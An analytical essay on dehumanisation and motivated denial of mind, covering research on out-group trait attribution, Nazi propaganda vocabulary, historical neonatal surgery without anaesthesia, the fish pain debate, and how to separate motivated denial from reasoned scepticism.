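1. People compare their own groups to animals too. Propagandists in Rwanda called the Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag.
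2. Propagandists also describe their targets in words that fit only humans. In a 1939 Nazi text, Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and beggars.
3. Associating two things is different from thinking them alike. A rat that has learned to link a grey square with food does not try to eat the square. White Americans who link Black people with apes in a laboratory task may likewise not think the two are similar.
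4. People who deny an out-group some mental states attribute others to it. They call drug addicts greedy, and the Nazis called Jews cunning.
5. People attribute some uniquely human traits to out-groups, such as spite and disloyalty, and may attribute more of them to out-groups than to their own group.
6. These supposed human qualities can be the reason for the violence. Lynch mobs in the American South often presented murder as justice.
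7. People often take good care of beings they consider less than human, including babies, pets and pandas.

The last challenge does little to weaken the idea that denying experience makes it easier to hurt someone, since people readily believe that babies can feel. The points about cunning and spite are more serious, because they concern people whose hostility depends on attributing a mind to the victim, whereas a meat-eater lowers her estimate of a cow's mind.

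Over explains animal insults differently. Calling people lice presents them as threatening, dirty, low in status and all alike, and a propagandist can do this whether or not anyone believes they are less than human. In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023), Enock and Over found that such insults worked by making the group seem less desirable. People who read them still thought the group had human traits, but bad ones, such as arrogance and corruption.

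### Cultured and corrupt

Plain dislike can also look like dehumanisation on a rating scale. The traits that separate humans from animals in Haslam's theory, such as refinement and rationality, are mostly desirable. People tend to think well of their own group, so they will probably rate it higher on these traits even if they consider everyone equally human.

Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, separated the two explanations. They first asked 30 people to rate how far each of sixty traits applied to humans rather than to other species, from −50 (only other species) to +50 (only humans). "Cultured", a compliment, averaged 38.3 and "corrupt", an accusation, averaged 39.0, so participants thought the two traits about equally human.

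In late 2019, the researchers asked 101 people who wanted Britain to remain in the European Union and 29 who wanted it to leave to rate how typical ten desirable and ten undesirable traits were of each side. The two sets of traits were equally human on average. Participants rated desirable traits such as "cultured" as more typical of their own side and undesirable traits such as "corrupt" as more typical of the other.

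Participants would have appeared to dehumanise their opponents if asked only about the desirable traits, and their own side if asked only about the undesirable ones. Across all twenty traits, their ratings of the two sides did not differ significantly. Enock and colleagues found the same reversal with immigrants and criminals.

Research on infrahumanisation seemed to answer this, because people also attribute more guilt and remorse, which are unpleasant, to their own group. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, a reply to her commentators, Over points out that guilt is still good to have because guilty people try to make amends, so attributing little guilt to a group is a way of calling its members bad.

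The same problem affects evidence that links dehumanisation to harm. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who attributed fewer human qualities to offenders wanted harsher punishments, and that their liking for the offender did not explain the link. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) reproduced the link in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. When they included undesirable human traits as well, participants' wish to punish depended on how many bad traits they attributed to the offender, not on how many human traits they denied him.

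This objection weakens research on human groups more than research on food animals. Being able to feel pain is neither a virtue nor a vice, so someone who dislikes a group has no obvious reason to deny that its members feel it. Questions about pain and fear are therefore less vulnerable to the objection than questions about refinement or warmth.

### The replies

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) complain in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that Over attacks "an unrecognizable straw man". Psychologists usually claim only that people see out-groups as somewhat less human, not that they take them for animals. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) also think, in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, that she exaggerates the theory, but they welcome her suggestions for research.

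According to Over, her critics also argued that spite and disloyalty are ways of judging humans, not human traits in themselves. The ratings for "cultured" and "corrupt" count against this, since people asked which traits set humans apart rated the two almost equally. Vaes (2023) gave a better reply in *Dehumanization after all*, repeating some of Enock and colleagues' studies with one change, which was to have each participant rate both how typical a trait was of a group and how human it was. Participants tended to see a trait as less typical of the out-group the more human they thought it was, and prejudice did not fully explain this. The two teams used similar traits and reached opposite conclusions, so the result seems to depend on how researchers measure humanness.

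Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, concede that no short list of traits can capture what people mean by "human". They instead record the brain's electrical activity while people look at faces. In four studies, participants saw a series of human faces with an occasional face that was 70 per cent doll. A response about 170 milliseconds after each face distinguished dolls from people equally well for the participant's own group and for out-groups. A later response, which is larger when an item stands out more, was smaller for out-groups in almost all the studies, suggesting that the doll stood out less among out-group faces. Vaes and colleagues conclude that people detect a mind in everyone but then attribute less mind to out-groups.

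Participants may simply have paid less attention to out-group faces. They also had nothing to gain from the people they saw, so the recordings are evidence about ordinary bias, not about denial motivated by self-interest.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith answers a different part of the objection. He had argued that people dehumanise others by attributing a subhuman essence to them, a hidden quality that makes them what they are. In his revised theory of 2016, the dehumaniser sees the victim as at once human in appearance and subhuman in essence, and finds the combination horrifying. This would explain how Esser could call the same people parasites and swindlers. A killer might humiliate a man he calls a louse because he still sees the man as human.

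One of Over's objections is that cartoon animals are also both human and non-human, yet nobody finds them horrifying. This is not decisive, because a talking mouse is an animal with human manners and Smith describes the reverse. Her other objection is harder to answer. If animal insults and accusations that make sense only against humans both fit Smith's theory, almost any hostile text will confirm it, so Smith needs to say what evidence would count against it. The puzzle hardly arises for Vaes and colleagues, because on their account people must detect a mind before they can downgrade it.

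### Saying openly that people are less than human

Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, tested whether calling people subhuman just expresses dislike. In the most common measure of such open dehumanisation, participants mark how evolved they think a group is on the "Ascent of Man" drawing, a row of figures from an ape-like ancestor to an upright human.

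Landry and colleagues pooled 120 studies with 128,022 participants. Open dehumanisation correlated more strongly with support for violence (0.35) than dislike did (0.16). When they put both into one model, dehumanisation still predicted support for violence (β = 0.30) and dislike no longer did (β = 0.04, interval −0.09 to 0.15).

Most of those studies measured dislike only as coldness towards a group, so the researchers ran new surveys that also asked about hatred, disgust and immorality. The 3,773 respondents were Americans, Russians and Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. Dehumanisation predicted support for extreme violence in every sample, even after they accounted for the other measures. In every sample except the Palestinian one, the researchers also asked people who had placed a group well below fully human whether they meant it. Of these 1,180 people,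 59 per cent said they did, and the rest said they had been expressing some other attitude.

The comparison was with dislike, not with subtler forms of dehumanisation such as infrahumanisation. Landry and colleagues cite earlier studies that included these subtler forms, in which the open form was generally the best predictor of support for violence. The open and subtle forms do not always occur together. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which people openly rated criminals as less than human without attributing fewer human traits or uniquely human emotions to them.

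Open dehumanisation therefore seems to be more than dislike, but it may not involve mind denial. Landry and colleagues say that the two camps often argue about different things, because by dehumanisation the critics usually mean mind denial while the defenders mean an open denial of humanity. A Ukrainian who calls Russian soldiers subhuman may still think they can plan a massacre. In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, Americans who rated illegal immigrants as less than fully human mostly explained their ratings by citing crime and law-breaking. They were blaming the immigrants, and people blame only those they think can choose.

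Landry and colleagues also ran an experiment with 753 Americans, some of whom read about and watched Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders or regretted the invasion of Ukraine. These participants dehumanised Russian soldiers less (*d* = 0.48) and were less willing to support war crimes against them (*d* = 0.40). The fall in dehumanisation statistically explained more of the fall in support for war crimes than any measure of dislike did. However, a soldier who shows remorse may also seem to deserve less punishment, and the experiment could not separate the effect of seeming more human from that of seeming less guilty.

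### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Mind denial may make some kinds of harm easier and have no effect on others. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham drew this distinction in a 2017 paper. *Instrumental violence* is harm people do to get something, such as money. *Moral violence* is harm they think the victim deserves.

In surveys, people who attributed less thought and feeling to the victims were more likely to support sweatshop labour, experiments on animals, and drone strikes that kill civilians. This did not predict support for the death penalty or for drone strikes that kill terrorists. In later experiments, participants read about a stranger and imagined harming him. Descriptions that made him seem less human left them more willing to hurt him for money, but no more willing to hurt him for something immoral he had done.

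Another of their results comes closer to motivated denial. Participants who imagined harming a stranger for money saw him as less human, although nobody had described him that way. Participants who imagined harming him for his bad behaviour did not see him as less human, and if he had seemed less than fully human to begin with, they came to see him as more human.

Over cites the paper in support of her objection, because thinking about a person's mind made people readier to punish him. It supports the theory of motivated denial equally well, since participants denied victims' minds when they stood to gain from harming them. However, they only imagined the gain. The stories also revealed more about the mind of a wrongdoer, who had made a choice, than about the mind of a stranger whom participants might hurt for money. A study could avoid both problems by paying participants to inflict a real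 but mild harm and describing every victim in the same words.

In a similar experiment on animals, *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* (2023) found that participants who came to attribute more experience to animals were less inclined to support harming them for human purposes. This effect was distinct from that of attributing agency. Much of the evidence is indirect, since the researchers traced the effect through participants' ratings of experience, and some estimates of the overall effect on willingness to harm were compatible with no effect.

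These findings suggest that interest may change only a perpetrator's beliefs about the mental capacities that matter for the harm, rather than leading him to deny the victim's mind as a whole. A buyer of cheap meat has an interest in believing that the animal feels less. Someone taking revenge does not need his victim to feel less, but he does need to see the victim as guilty, so interest should raise his estimate of the victim's agency. A theory that predicts both lower and higher estimates could explain any result after the fact, so to test it, researchers have to say in advance what the perpetrator wants from the victim.

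### Words for Jewish minds in Nazi propaganda

The Nazi persecution of the Jews involved both plunder and accusations of conspiracy. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, examined how Nazi propaganda described Jewish minds as persecution turned into genocide. They took English translations of 140 texts published between November 1927 and April 1945 and extracted the 57,011 words that referred to Jews. They counted by computer the words for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and the words for agency, such as "plan" and "think". They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces began to murder Jewish civilians indiscriminately.

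Experience words became rarer in the years before July 1941 (p = 0.032), falling by roughly two thirds of a word per hundred over almost fourteen years. Agency words stayed level until July 1941 and then jumped by about half a word per hundred. The words that became more common included "plans", "evil", "sadistic" and "hatred".

Landry and colleagues suggest that denying Jews feelings weakened moral concern before the killing, and that portraying them as scheming enemies then helped to justify it. This fits the narrower claim well, because the propagandists wrote less about what Jews could suffer and later more about what they supposedly intended.

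The comparison text supports the finding about experience words but not the one about agency words. The researchers counted the same kinds of words in passages from the same publications that did not refer to Jews. Experience words became more common there before July 1941, so the fall was specific to passages about Jews. But agency words jumped in both sets of passages by nearly the same amount (0.45 against 0.47), and wartime writing may have contained more talk of plans and aims. Agency words went on rising only in the passages about Jews, and that later rise narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064).

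The data are also sparse, as only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse. Most of the gaps fall before July 1941, in the period when experience words declined. Word counts also don't distinguish whether "hatred" in a passage about Jews refers to something they felt or something others felt towards them, and they don't show what the propagandists believed.

The sociologist Aliza Luft, whose research Brennan and colleagues describe, argues that dehumanising talk sometimes follows violence and helps killers live with what they have done. This is plausible for men who had shot civilians, but the laboratory evidence that people deny victims' minds after harm is weak, as the failed replication with British participants showed.

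### What the account still covers

The theory of motivated denial fits best where suffering is a side effect and the person who benefits doesn't need the victim to feel anything. Eating meat is the clearest case. Buying clothes made in sweatshops is another, although the study of British shoppers found no denial. The theory also fits animal experiments and bombing that kills bystanders, where planners want the result and would prefer that nobody suffered.

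Motivated denial only partly fits cases where someone has to control the victim to make a profit, as slaveholders did. A trafficker relies on his victims' fear, so a survey that asked him only about that fear would probably find no denial. A researcher would also have to ask about the victims' hopes and griefs.

Motivated denial of mind does not explain torture, lynching or revenge, because the perpetrators want their victims to suffer. Some may call their victims animals and mean it, but they gain nothing by believing that the victims cannot feel.

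## Scientists, doctors and industries

Surgeons want their patients to live, laboratory scientists want results, and fish farmers want a harvest. Most would prefer that nobody suffered. They can also avoid an unwelcome conclusion by asking for more proof, which shoppers rarely do.

If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that trout feel pain when hooked, someone who goes by the balance of probability will say that they do, while someone who insists on 95 per cent certainty will say that this has not been shown. The two can disagree like this while accepting the same experiments and the same 70 per cent estimate. If the stricter one sells trout, his income may have influenced how much certainty he demands without affecting his estimate. A survey that asked him how likely trout are to feel pain would not detect any denial.

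Motivated reasoning is harder to detect in a strict standard of proof than in criticism of a single unwelcome study, because a strict standard looks like good science and often is. But until someone meets that standard, people usually carry on as though the animal felt nothing.

### Rules against reading too much into animals

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that scientists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. His fox terrier could lift the latch of the garden gate with its head and let itself out. Morgan had watched it push its head through the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch. He concluded that the dog was repeating what had worked, though a visitor might have thought it understood latches.

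Morgan's canon is a good defence against anecdotes that exaggerate animals' intelligence, but it has less bearing on pain than people often assume. Morgan was ranking kinds of thinking, and feeling pain is not obviously a high faculty. He also believed that animals have experiences. Someone who takes the canon to mean that we should always prefer the explanation that assumes the least mental life will describe a yelping dog as a mechanism that feels nothing.

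Behaviourists, who dominated the study of animal behaviour for much of the twentieth century, left feelings out of it. Their founder, the American psychologist John B. Watson, wrote in 1913 that scientists could assume consciousness to be present or absent anywhere without affecting the study of behaviour "by one jot or one tittle". Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) point out in *Animal emotions and consciousness* that Watson and B. F. Skinner also frowned on studying human emotions, so they did not invent the rule to suit people who use animals. The rule still had more effect on animals, because people can talk about their feelings and nobody outside a laboratory stopped believing in them.

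In 1999 the primatologist Frans de Waal used the term *anthropodenial* for refusing to recognise qualities that animals share with us, the opposite error to *anthropomorphism*, which is projecting human qualities onto animals. He argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the same mental process probably lies behind the behaviour in both. Explaining a human embrace by affection and a chimpanzee's embrace by something else requires two causes where one would do. A preference for simple explanations can therefore also support attributing feelings to animals.

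Many researchers now accept de Waal's charge. Zipple and colleagues surveyed 100 people who study animal behaviour, nearly half of them graduate students. Eighty-nine per cent agreed that ignoring animal emotions risks anthropodenial, while 49 per cent agreed that discussing them risks anthropomorphism.

The researchers still showed the old caution in their answers to the other questions. Across eight groups of animals, from primates to insects, the more confident they were on average about a group, the more widely they attributed emotions to it (R² = 0.92). Very few were confident that any group lacked emotions or consciousness, but when they were unsure, they tended to answer as though it did. One researcher, who had said that no animals besides humans are conscious, explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess", although saying that no other animal is conscious is also a guess.

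This habit may have little to do with interest. Some respondents presumably experiment on animals and would face stricter rules if committees gave more weight to animals' feelings, but Zipple and colleagues did not test whether those respondents were more cautious than the rest. Seventy-one per cent of respondents wanted their field to do more to encourage research on animal feelings, which seems unlikely if they feared the answer. However, respondents chose to take part, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to.

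Researchers have usually treated an animal as unconscious unless someone could show otherwise. In *Everything and nothing is conscious*, Sebo (2026) argues that different assumptions suit different purposes, and that assuming consciousness may often be better for both science and ethics.

### Operating on newborns

Doctors who doubted that newborn babies feel pain were trying to save the babies' lives, and they probably did not profit from their doubt. The case shows that demanding a high standard of proof can lead people to doubt even a baby's pain when they have no commercial motive.

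Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report on operations to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes after birth. Seventy-seven per cent of the babies received only a muscle relaxant, sometimes with nitrous oxide. Muscle relaxants paralyse the body without dulling pain, and nitrous oxide is a weak anaesthetic. A paralysed baby cannot cry or pull away, so the muscle relaxant also hid signs of pain that might have changed a surgeon's mind.

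Doctors had several reasons for thinking it acceptable to withhold pain relief from newborns. According to *The fetal pain paradox*, clinicians disregarded the distress they could see because early studies of the nervous system had concluded that newborns lacked the brain structures and connections needed for pain. *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain* recounts that others took the distress for reflexes. *Frontiers in Pain Research* describes a further reason, the belief that anaesthetics would poison a newborn's heart. *Fetal Pain* judges that many clinicians in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than any evidence that newborns felt nothing.

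A survey of paediatric anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland in the late 1980s supports that judgement. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* reports that 13 per cent thought babies in one of the youngest age groups felt no pain, and 7 per cent thought the same of another group. Most did not deny that these babies felt pain, and a similar survey seven years later found nobody who denied it. Research on newborn pain was already well known by the time of the earlier survey, so some anaesthetists may have changed their minds before it.

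The doctors mainly gained protection from blame and distress. If a baby died of too much opiate on the operating table, everyone would know what had killed it, but if it died days after an operation without pain relief, people would probably blame its prematurity or illness. Nurses and doctors who put needles into babies all day would also have found the work easier if they thought the crying was a reflex. These benefits don't prove that they reasoned badly, because the drugs were dangerous and newborns do process them differently from adults. But doctors wanted strong evidence that newborns feel pain before they would accept the risk of the drugs, and did not ask for equally strong evidence that babies could safely go without them.

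Kanwaljeet Anand, a paediatric anaesthetist, and his colleagues tested that neglected half of the question in the mid-1980s. They gave nitrous oxide to 16 premature babies having surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, and also gave some of them fentanyl, a strong opiate. The babies without fentanyl had raised levels of the stress hormones adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol for up to 24 hours after surgery. The babies who received it needed less help from a ventilator afterwards and had fewer problems with their circulation and metabolism. In another trial, with 36 newborns having other operations, adding the anaesthetic gas halothane lowered the peak levels of the same hormones.

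A trial of sixteen babies is very small, and stress hormones do not prove that anyone feels pain. A determined sceptic could have said that the hormones were one more reflex. The trials were persuasive because the drug that doctors had feared left the babies in better health. In 1987, Anand and his colleagues published the fentanyl trial, and Anand and Paul Hickey published an influential review of newborn pain. After that, doctors had a good reason to give newborns anaesthetics even if they were not sure that newborns feel pain.

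Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, credits this change as much to stories such as that of Jeffrey Lawson as to research. Jeffrey was a premature baby who had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died, and his mother, Jill Lawson, made the case public. Even so, according to *New techniques, new challenges*, clinicians were slow to act on the findings.

Doctors who accept that newborns feel pain may still fail to treat it or to recognise it in a particular procedure. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, a trial protocol, cites an average of ten painful procedures a day for a baby in intensive care. Staff give specific pain relief less than a quarter of the time, even if skin-to-skin contact with the mother is counted. In the survey of newborn units in Nigeria, every respondent agreed that newborns feel pain,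 but fewer than a fifth of the doctors recognised drawing blood from a vein as painful.

### The dispute over fish pain

*A Kettle of Fish* puts the value of the fish trade at about 180 billion US dollars in 2018. *Ethics and Care* suggests that the argument about fish pain is so heated because protecting fish welfare would have clear consequences for commercial fishing, fish farming, the aquarium trade and angling.

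The dispute depends on the difference between *nociception*, the nervous system's detection of damage, and pain, which is felt. People pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the burn, so a rapid withdrawal does not show that an animal feels anything. In 2003 the biologist Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues reported that rainbow trout have nerve endings in the face that respond to damage. The team then injected bee venom or acetic acid into the lips of some trout. These fish breathed faster, rocked from side to side and took much longer to start feeding again than fish injected with salt water. Some of those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. In a separate experiment, morphine reduced the rocking and rubbing. A simple reflex is unlikely to stop a fish from feeding for hours. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reviews later research, which found that fish learn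 to avoid harmful places and weigh that avoidance against other things they want.

The main argument against fish pain is that fish lack the brain structure it requires. The neuroscientist James Rose argued in 2002 that humans need the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, to feel pain, and that fish have nothing like it. The neuroscientist Brian Key has since argued along similar lines. On this view the trout felt nothing, even during the rubbing. Complicated behaviour can occur without awareness, as the sceptics say. But birds also lack a layered neocortex of the mammalian kind, and few people conclude that a hen with a broken leg feels nothing. Another part of the brain might do the same job in fish.

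*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* concludes that both sides claim too much, because no existing test can show whether a non-human animal is conscious. It also finds more commentary than new data, since only 43 per cent of the papers citing Sneddon's work report experiments. *Fish welfare in a changing world*, a 2026 review, describes growing evidence that fish feel pain, but its authors range from strong sceptics to people who fully accept the idea. Since they worked on the same review, differences in what they had read are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, and they probably also differ in how much evidence they require.

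Birch (2025) writes in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that some sceptics about fish sentience depend financially on aquaculture. He does not name them or say how many there are, so his remark does not show that people with ties to the industry are more sceptical than others. Showing that would require comparing funding and conclusions across the whole literature. Fish welfare scientists have an interest in the opposite conclusion, since their careers would suffer if fish turned out to feel nothing.

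People who earn their living from fish do not always deny that fish feel. *Wild Fish Welfare in UK Commercial Sea Fisheries* reports interviews with people connected with the British fishing industry, all of whom accepted that fish are sentient. Most also believed that fish feel pain. An industry representative said of fish pain, "I just think as humans we ignore it". Two academic scientists and one person from the industry preferred to talk about measurable stress, because they thought that talking about pain became a distraction when dealing with the industry. Talking about stress lets people discuss how to handle fish better without first settling whether fish suffer, and it also lets the industry avoid the more disturbing word "pain".

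The effect of interest on the standard of proof is clearer in laboratories. *But It's Just a Fish*, about British research aquariums, cites Schroeder and Mocho's warning that scientists applying for licences to experiment on fish may play down the evidence that fish feel pain, stress that nobody has proved it, and treat the lack of proof as "carte blanche" to give no painkillers. In one case, a researcher obtained permission to withhold pain relief after invasive surgery partly by citing published arguments that fish probably do not feel the emotional side of pain. The application also argued that drugs might distort the results. Uncertainty about pain could equally be a reason to give painkillers, unless someone has already decided that the pain must be proved first.

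### Sceptics with nothing to gain

Birch is a philosopher at the London School of Economics who helped organise the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a 2024 statement in favour of taking animal minds seriously that 536 scientists and philosophers have signed. He says that it "can be tempting to accuse skeptics of motivated reasoning", and gives two reasons why. Descartes, Thomas Henry Huxley and Watson shaped scientific doubt about animal consciousness, and all three prominently defended vivisection, the cutting into live animals for research. Some of today's sceptics about fish consciousness depend on aquaculture.

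Birch then warns against generalising. Many sceptics gain neither money nor professional advantage from their doubts. He cites the neuroscientists Edmund Rolls, Joseph LeDoux and Hakwan Lau, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and the philosopher Peter Carruthers, and says that there are reasonable sceptics among the people he cites. He calls himself one too, since he often argues the sceptical case in his head as honestly as he can to see how strong it is.

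Even the three defenders of vivisection are weaker examples of motivated denial than they first appear. Descartes told More that his view absolved people who kill animals, but only after giving his other reasons for it. Huxley, the Victorian biologist, argued in 1874 that consciousness has no effect on the muscles, just as steam from a train's whistle has no effect on the engine. He thought this was true of humans too, and he said in the same lecture that animals are probably conscious. Watson refused to discuss feeling in humans as well as in animals. A theory that separated dogs from people would have been more useful for justifying vivisection.

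Birch writes the rest of his essay as a conversation between three characters, which shows the difference between doubting and making excuses. Skepticus starts from *blindsight*, a rare condition in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas report seeing nothing in some or all of their field of vision but can still use visual information. One man who said he was completely blind walked down a corridor, avoiding obstacles. If a human can do that without conscious sight, an animal's skilful behaviour does not prove that it is conscious.

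Skepticus then sets two conditions. Scientists should explain an effect by a cause only if they have independent evidence that the cause exists and can produce the effect. They should not count anyone's private experience as evidence. Together, these conditions make it impossible for any experiment to show that an animal acts because of a feeling.

Moderus, who takes the middle position, replies that we believe in other people's feelings because those feelings best explain their behaviour, and that the same kind of inference works for a dog chasing a ball. He would accept private experience as tentative evidence. He also points out that scientists have traditionally worried more about asserting something false than about missing something true. He thinks that balance is wrong when the treatment of animals depends on the answer.

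Credulus, who thinks animals' feelings are obvious, objects that scientists' doubts have led them to keep quiet about suffering on farms and in laboratories. Skepticus keeps his doubts but replies that they do not make cruelty acceptable, and that governments can still err on the side of caution when they set welfare rules.

An expert with no stake in the question can require strong evidence before accepting as established science that an animal feels pain, but much weaker evidence before giving it a painkiller. A company that would rather not pay for the painkiller can then quote the expert on the science and leave out the advice about caution. The company doesn't need to influence what experts believe, because it can choose which ones to cite.

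### Comparing laypeople with researchers

No one can check beliefs about animal minds against known answers, so *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals* (Jaeger, Leach and Zipple, 2025) compares the public's beliefs with those of experts. It tests whether a nationally representative sample of 444 American adults is more or less sceptical than 100 behavioural ecologists, evolutionary biologists and other animal researchers. Research on anthropomorphism suggests that ordinary people attribute too much mental life to animals, while research on motivated denial suggests that they attribute too little.

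A difference in either direction needs careful interpretation, because experts have biases too. The 100 researchers appear to be those Zipple and colleagues surveyed, and those respondents tended to say no when they were unsure. Laypeople who attributed more feeling to insects than these researchers did might simply be less cautious. Of the researchers surveyed, 81 per cent said that an animal need not be closely related to humans to have emotions, but 68 per cent admitted that closeness to humans had influenced their answers.

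A better test of motive would be whether laypeople and experts differ most over the animals that laypeople eat. The survey by Zipple and colleagues cannot provide the expert data for this test, because it grouped pigs and dogs together as "other mammals". *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that the public more readily recognises consciousness in dogs than in pigs, despite comparable evidence, and is much less willing to attribute it to fish than to mammals. People's wish to eat pigs could explain the difference between dogs and pigs, but so could their experience of living with dogs.

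Some of the public's scepticism about animal minds seems too widespread to depend on who stands to gain from it. In a study of 15 countries, Neldner et al. (2026) found that people generally think animals have thoughts and feelings but deny that their thoughts are like ours. This view appeared early in childhood in every society and remained stable throughout life. Beliefs about whether animals' feelings are like ours varied more between cultures.

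### Reasons to see more mind

Interest can also lead people to attribute more mind than the evidence supports. In 2008 the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues tested whether people who lack company find it in objects and animals. Lonelier people were more likely to attribute minds to gadgets, such as an alarm clock that runs away from its owner. In another experiment, participants who had watched a film clip about isolation were more likely than others to describe a pet as thoughtful, considerate or sympathetic. The samples were small, but the clip told participants nothing new about the pet, so information cannot explain the difference. The qualities they chose also fit the motive, because lonely people have more reason to want a pet to be considerate than to be clever.

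Pet owners gain something similar all the time, because affection means more if the animal returns it, but they also spend years watching their animals. *On the nature of grief* describes a survey of 907 British owners, who reported grief in 49 per cent of dogs, 40 per cent of cats and 23 per cent of hamsters. Owners reported fear and joy far more often than grief or guilt, and with more confidence, so they did not attribute every emotion indiscriminately. Anthropomorphic bias could still have raised all the figures.

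Owners do not always have an interest in believing that their animals have rich minds, either. A man who leaves his dog alone for ten hours a day may prefer to think that it sleeps and does not miss him.

*Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* found that people with more urban experience of animals were more likely to attribute consciousness and mind to them. Affection or knowledge could explain this, as with the stockman and the city vegetarian.

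Campaigners need the public to believe that animals suffer, and vivid claims attract more attention and donations than hesitant ones. Much of their confidence probably comes from selection, since the people who join campaigns for hens are those already convinced that hens suffer. Experts who speak in public may be unrepresentative for the same reason. Zipple and colleagues found that the researchers most confident in their answers were also the most comfortable stating them at a professional meeting. Of those confident about fish, 81 per cent attributed emotions to most or all fish species, compared with 52 per cent of the whole sample. For insects the figures were 45 and 25 per cent. A newspaper that quotes only confident scientists will make the field seem surer of animal feelings than it is.

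In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) apply the lessons of the animal case to artificial intelligence, and expect psychological, social and economic factors to shape whether people think it is conscious. According to a summary by dankrawczyk in *Weekly Psych Update*, they expect people to see more of a mind in an AI companion than in an AI tool, as they do in pets compared with livestock. Companies that sell AI have motives both to claim and to deny that it is conscious. An article in Scientific American warns that a company that calls its product conscious could blame the product for the harm it does. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* suggests that companies make their systems deny being conscious so as not to upset customers. Users' motives also differ. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night may want it to care about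 her, while someone who gives it dull work all day has a reason to hope that it feels nothing.

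## Telling motivated denial from reasoned doubt

Suppose a pig farmer and a vegetarian read the same study, in which scientists conclude that pigs grieve for dead companions. The farmer thinks the study is poor and the vegetarian finds it convincing. Both may have reasoned correctly, even though each seems to have judged the science by what they would like to be true.

### How careful readers come to disagree

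Suppose both readers begin by giving the study a 50 per cent chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. The vegetarian starts out 90 per cent sure that pigs grieve, while the farmer thinks it only 10 per cent likely. By Bayes' theorem, a report that pigs grieve should make the vegetarian 96 per cent sure and the farmer 25 per cent. The vegetarian should also now think the study 64 per cent likely to be sound, but the farmer only 17 per cent, because given his starting view, an unsound study was more likely than a sound one to produce that result.

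The farmer's reaction to the study doesn't show whether his doubt is motivated. He counts its unwelcome result as evidence against it, which seems like making excuses, but he would be just as suspicious of a report that pigs recognise the national anthem, which would not affect anyone's income. His low initial estimate of pigs' mental abilities may come from thirty years of watching them or from a wish to avoid guilt.

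Even if researchers know what someone believed before and after reading a piece of evidence, they cannot tell whether she reasoned well unless they also know what she took the evidence to mean. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace this problem to a 1993 paper by Jonathan Koehler.

The political scientist Andrew Little gave the problem a stronger form in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. He modelled people who want to be accurate but also want a particular answer. Each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone with no such wish who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Suppose a woman's appetite for pork divides her odds that pigs feel pain by three, whatever she reads. Someone without that appetite who began with odds a third as high would agree with her after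 every report, so nobody could tell them apart by watching how they respond to evidence. The woman also can't defend herself against the charge of bias by showing that a reasonable person could have reached her beliefs, because a motivated person could have reached them too.

Random assignment doesn't always separate motivated denial from reasoned doubt. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common experimental designs. In one, participants read about a study with the same methods but a conclusion they either like or dislike. In the other, they read the same information, endorsed by either their own side or the opposing side. Both designs vary more than whether participants welcome the information, because they may also find an unwelcome conclusion less plausible or an opponent less reliable. An experiment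 that asks meat-eaters to judge the same study of either pigs or dogs has this flaw, because they probably already had different beliefs about the two species.

Leach and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by using an updating task whose hints had a known accuracy. Such a task can show that people make errors, but not why they make them. Little and Nunnari add that these designs are unrealistic, since people rarely know how likely news is to be true.

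### Four tests

A wish to deny animal minds and a low starting belief in them have the same effect until the wish changes, so a change in the price of meat, which could change the wish, would be a very useful test. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a convincing test must vary the wish itself, and that earlier experiments have not done so cleanly. The table lists the meat-price test and three others that can supplement it.

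| Test | Result that suggests motive | Result that suggests reasoned doubt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what people stand to gain and keep the evidence the same | They attribute less mind when they gain more | Their estimates stay the same | The change may also tell them something about the animal |
| Ask people who gain nothing | They attribute more mind on the same evidence | They doubt as much as those who gain | They may know less, or have other motives |
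| Compare the proof people demand for a species they use and one they don't | They demand more for the species they use | They apply one standard to both | They may have good reasons to expect a difference |
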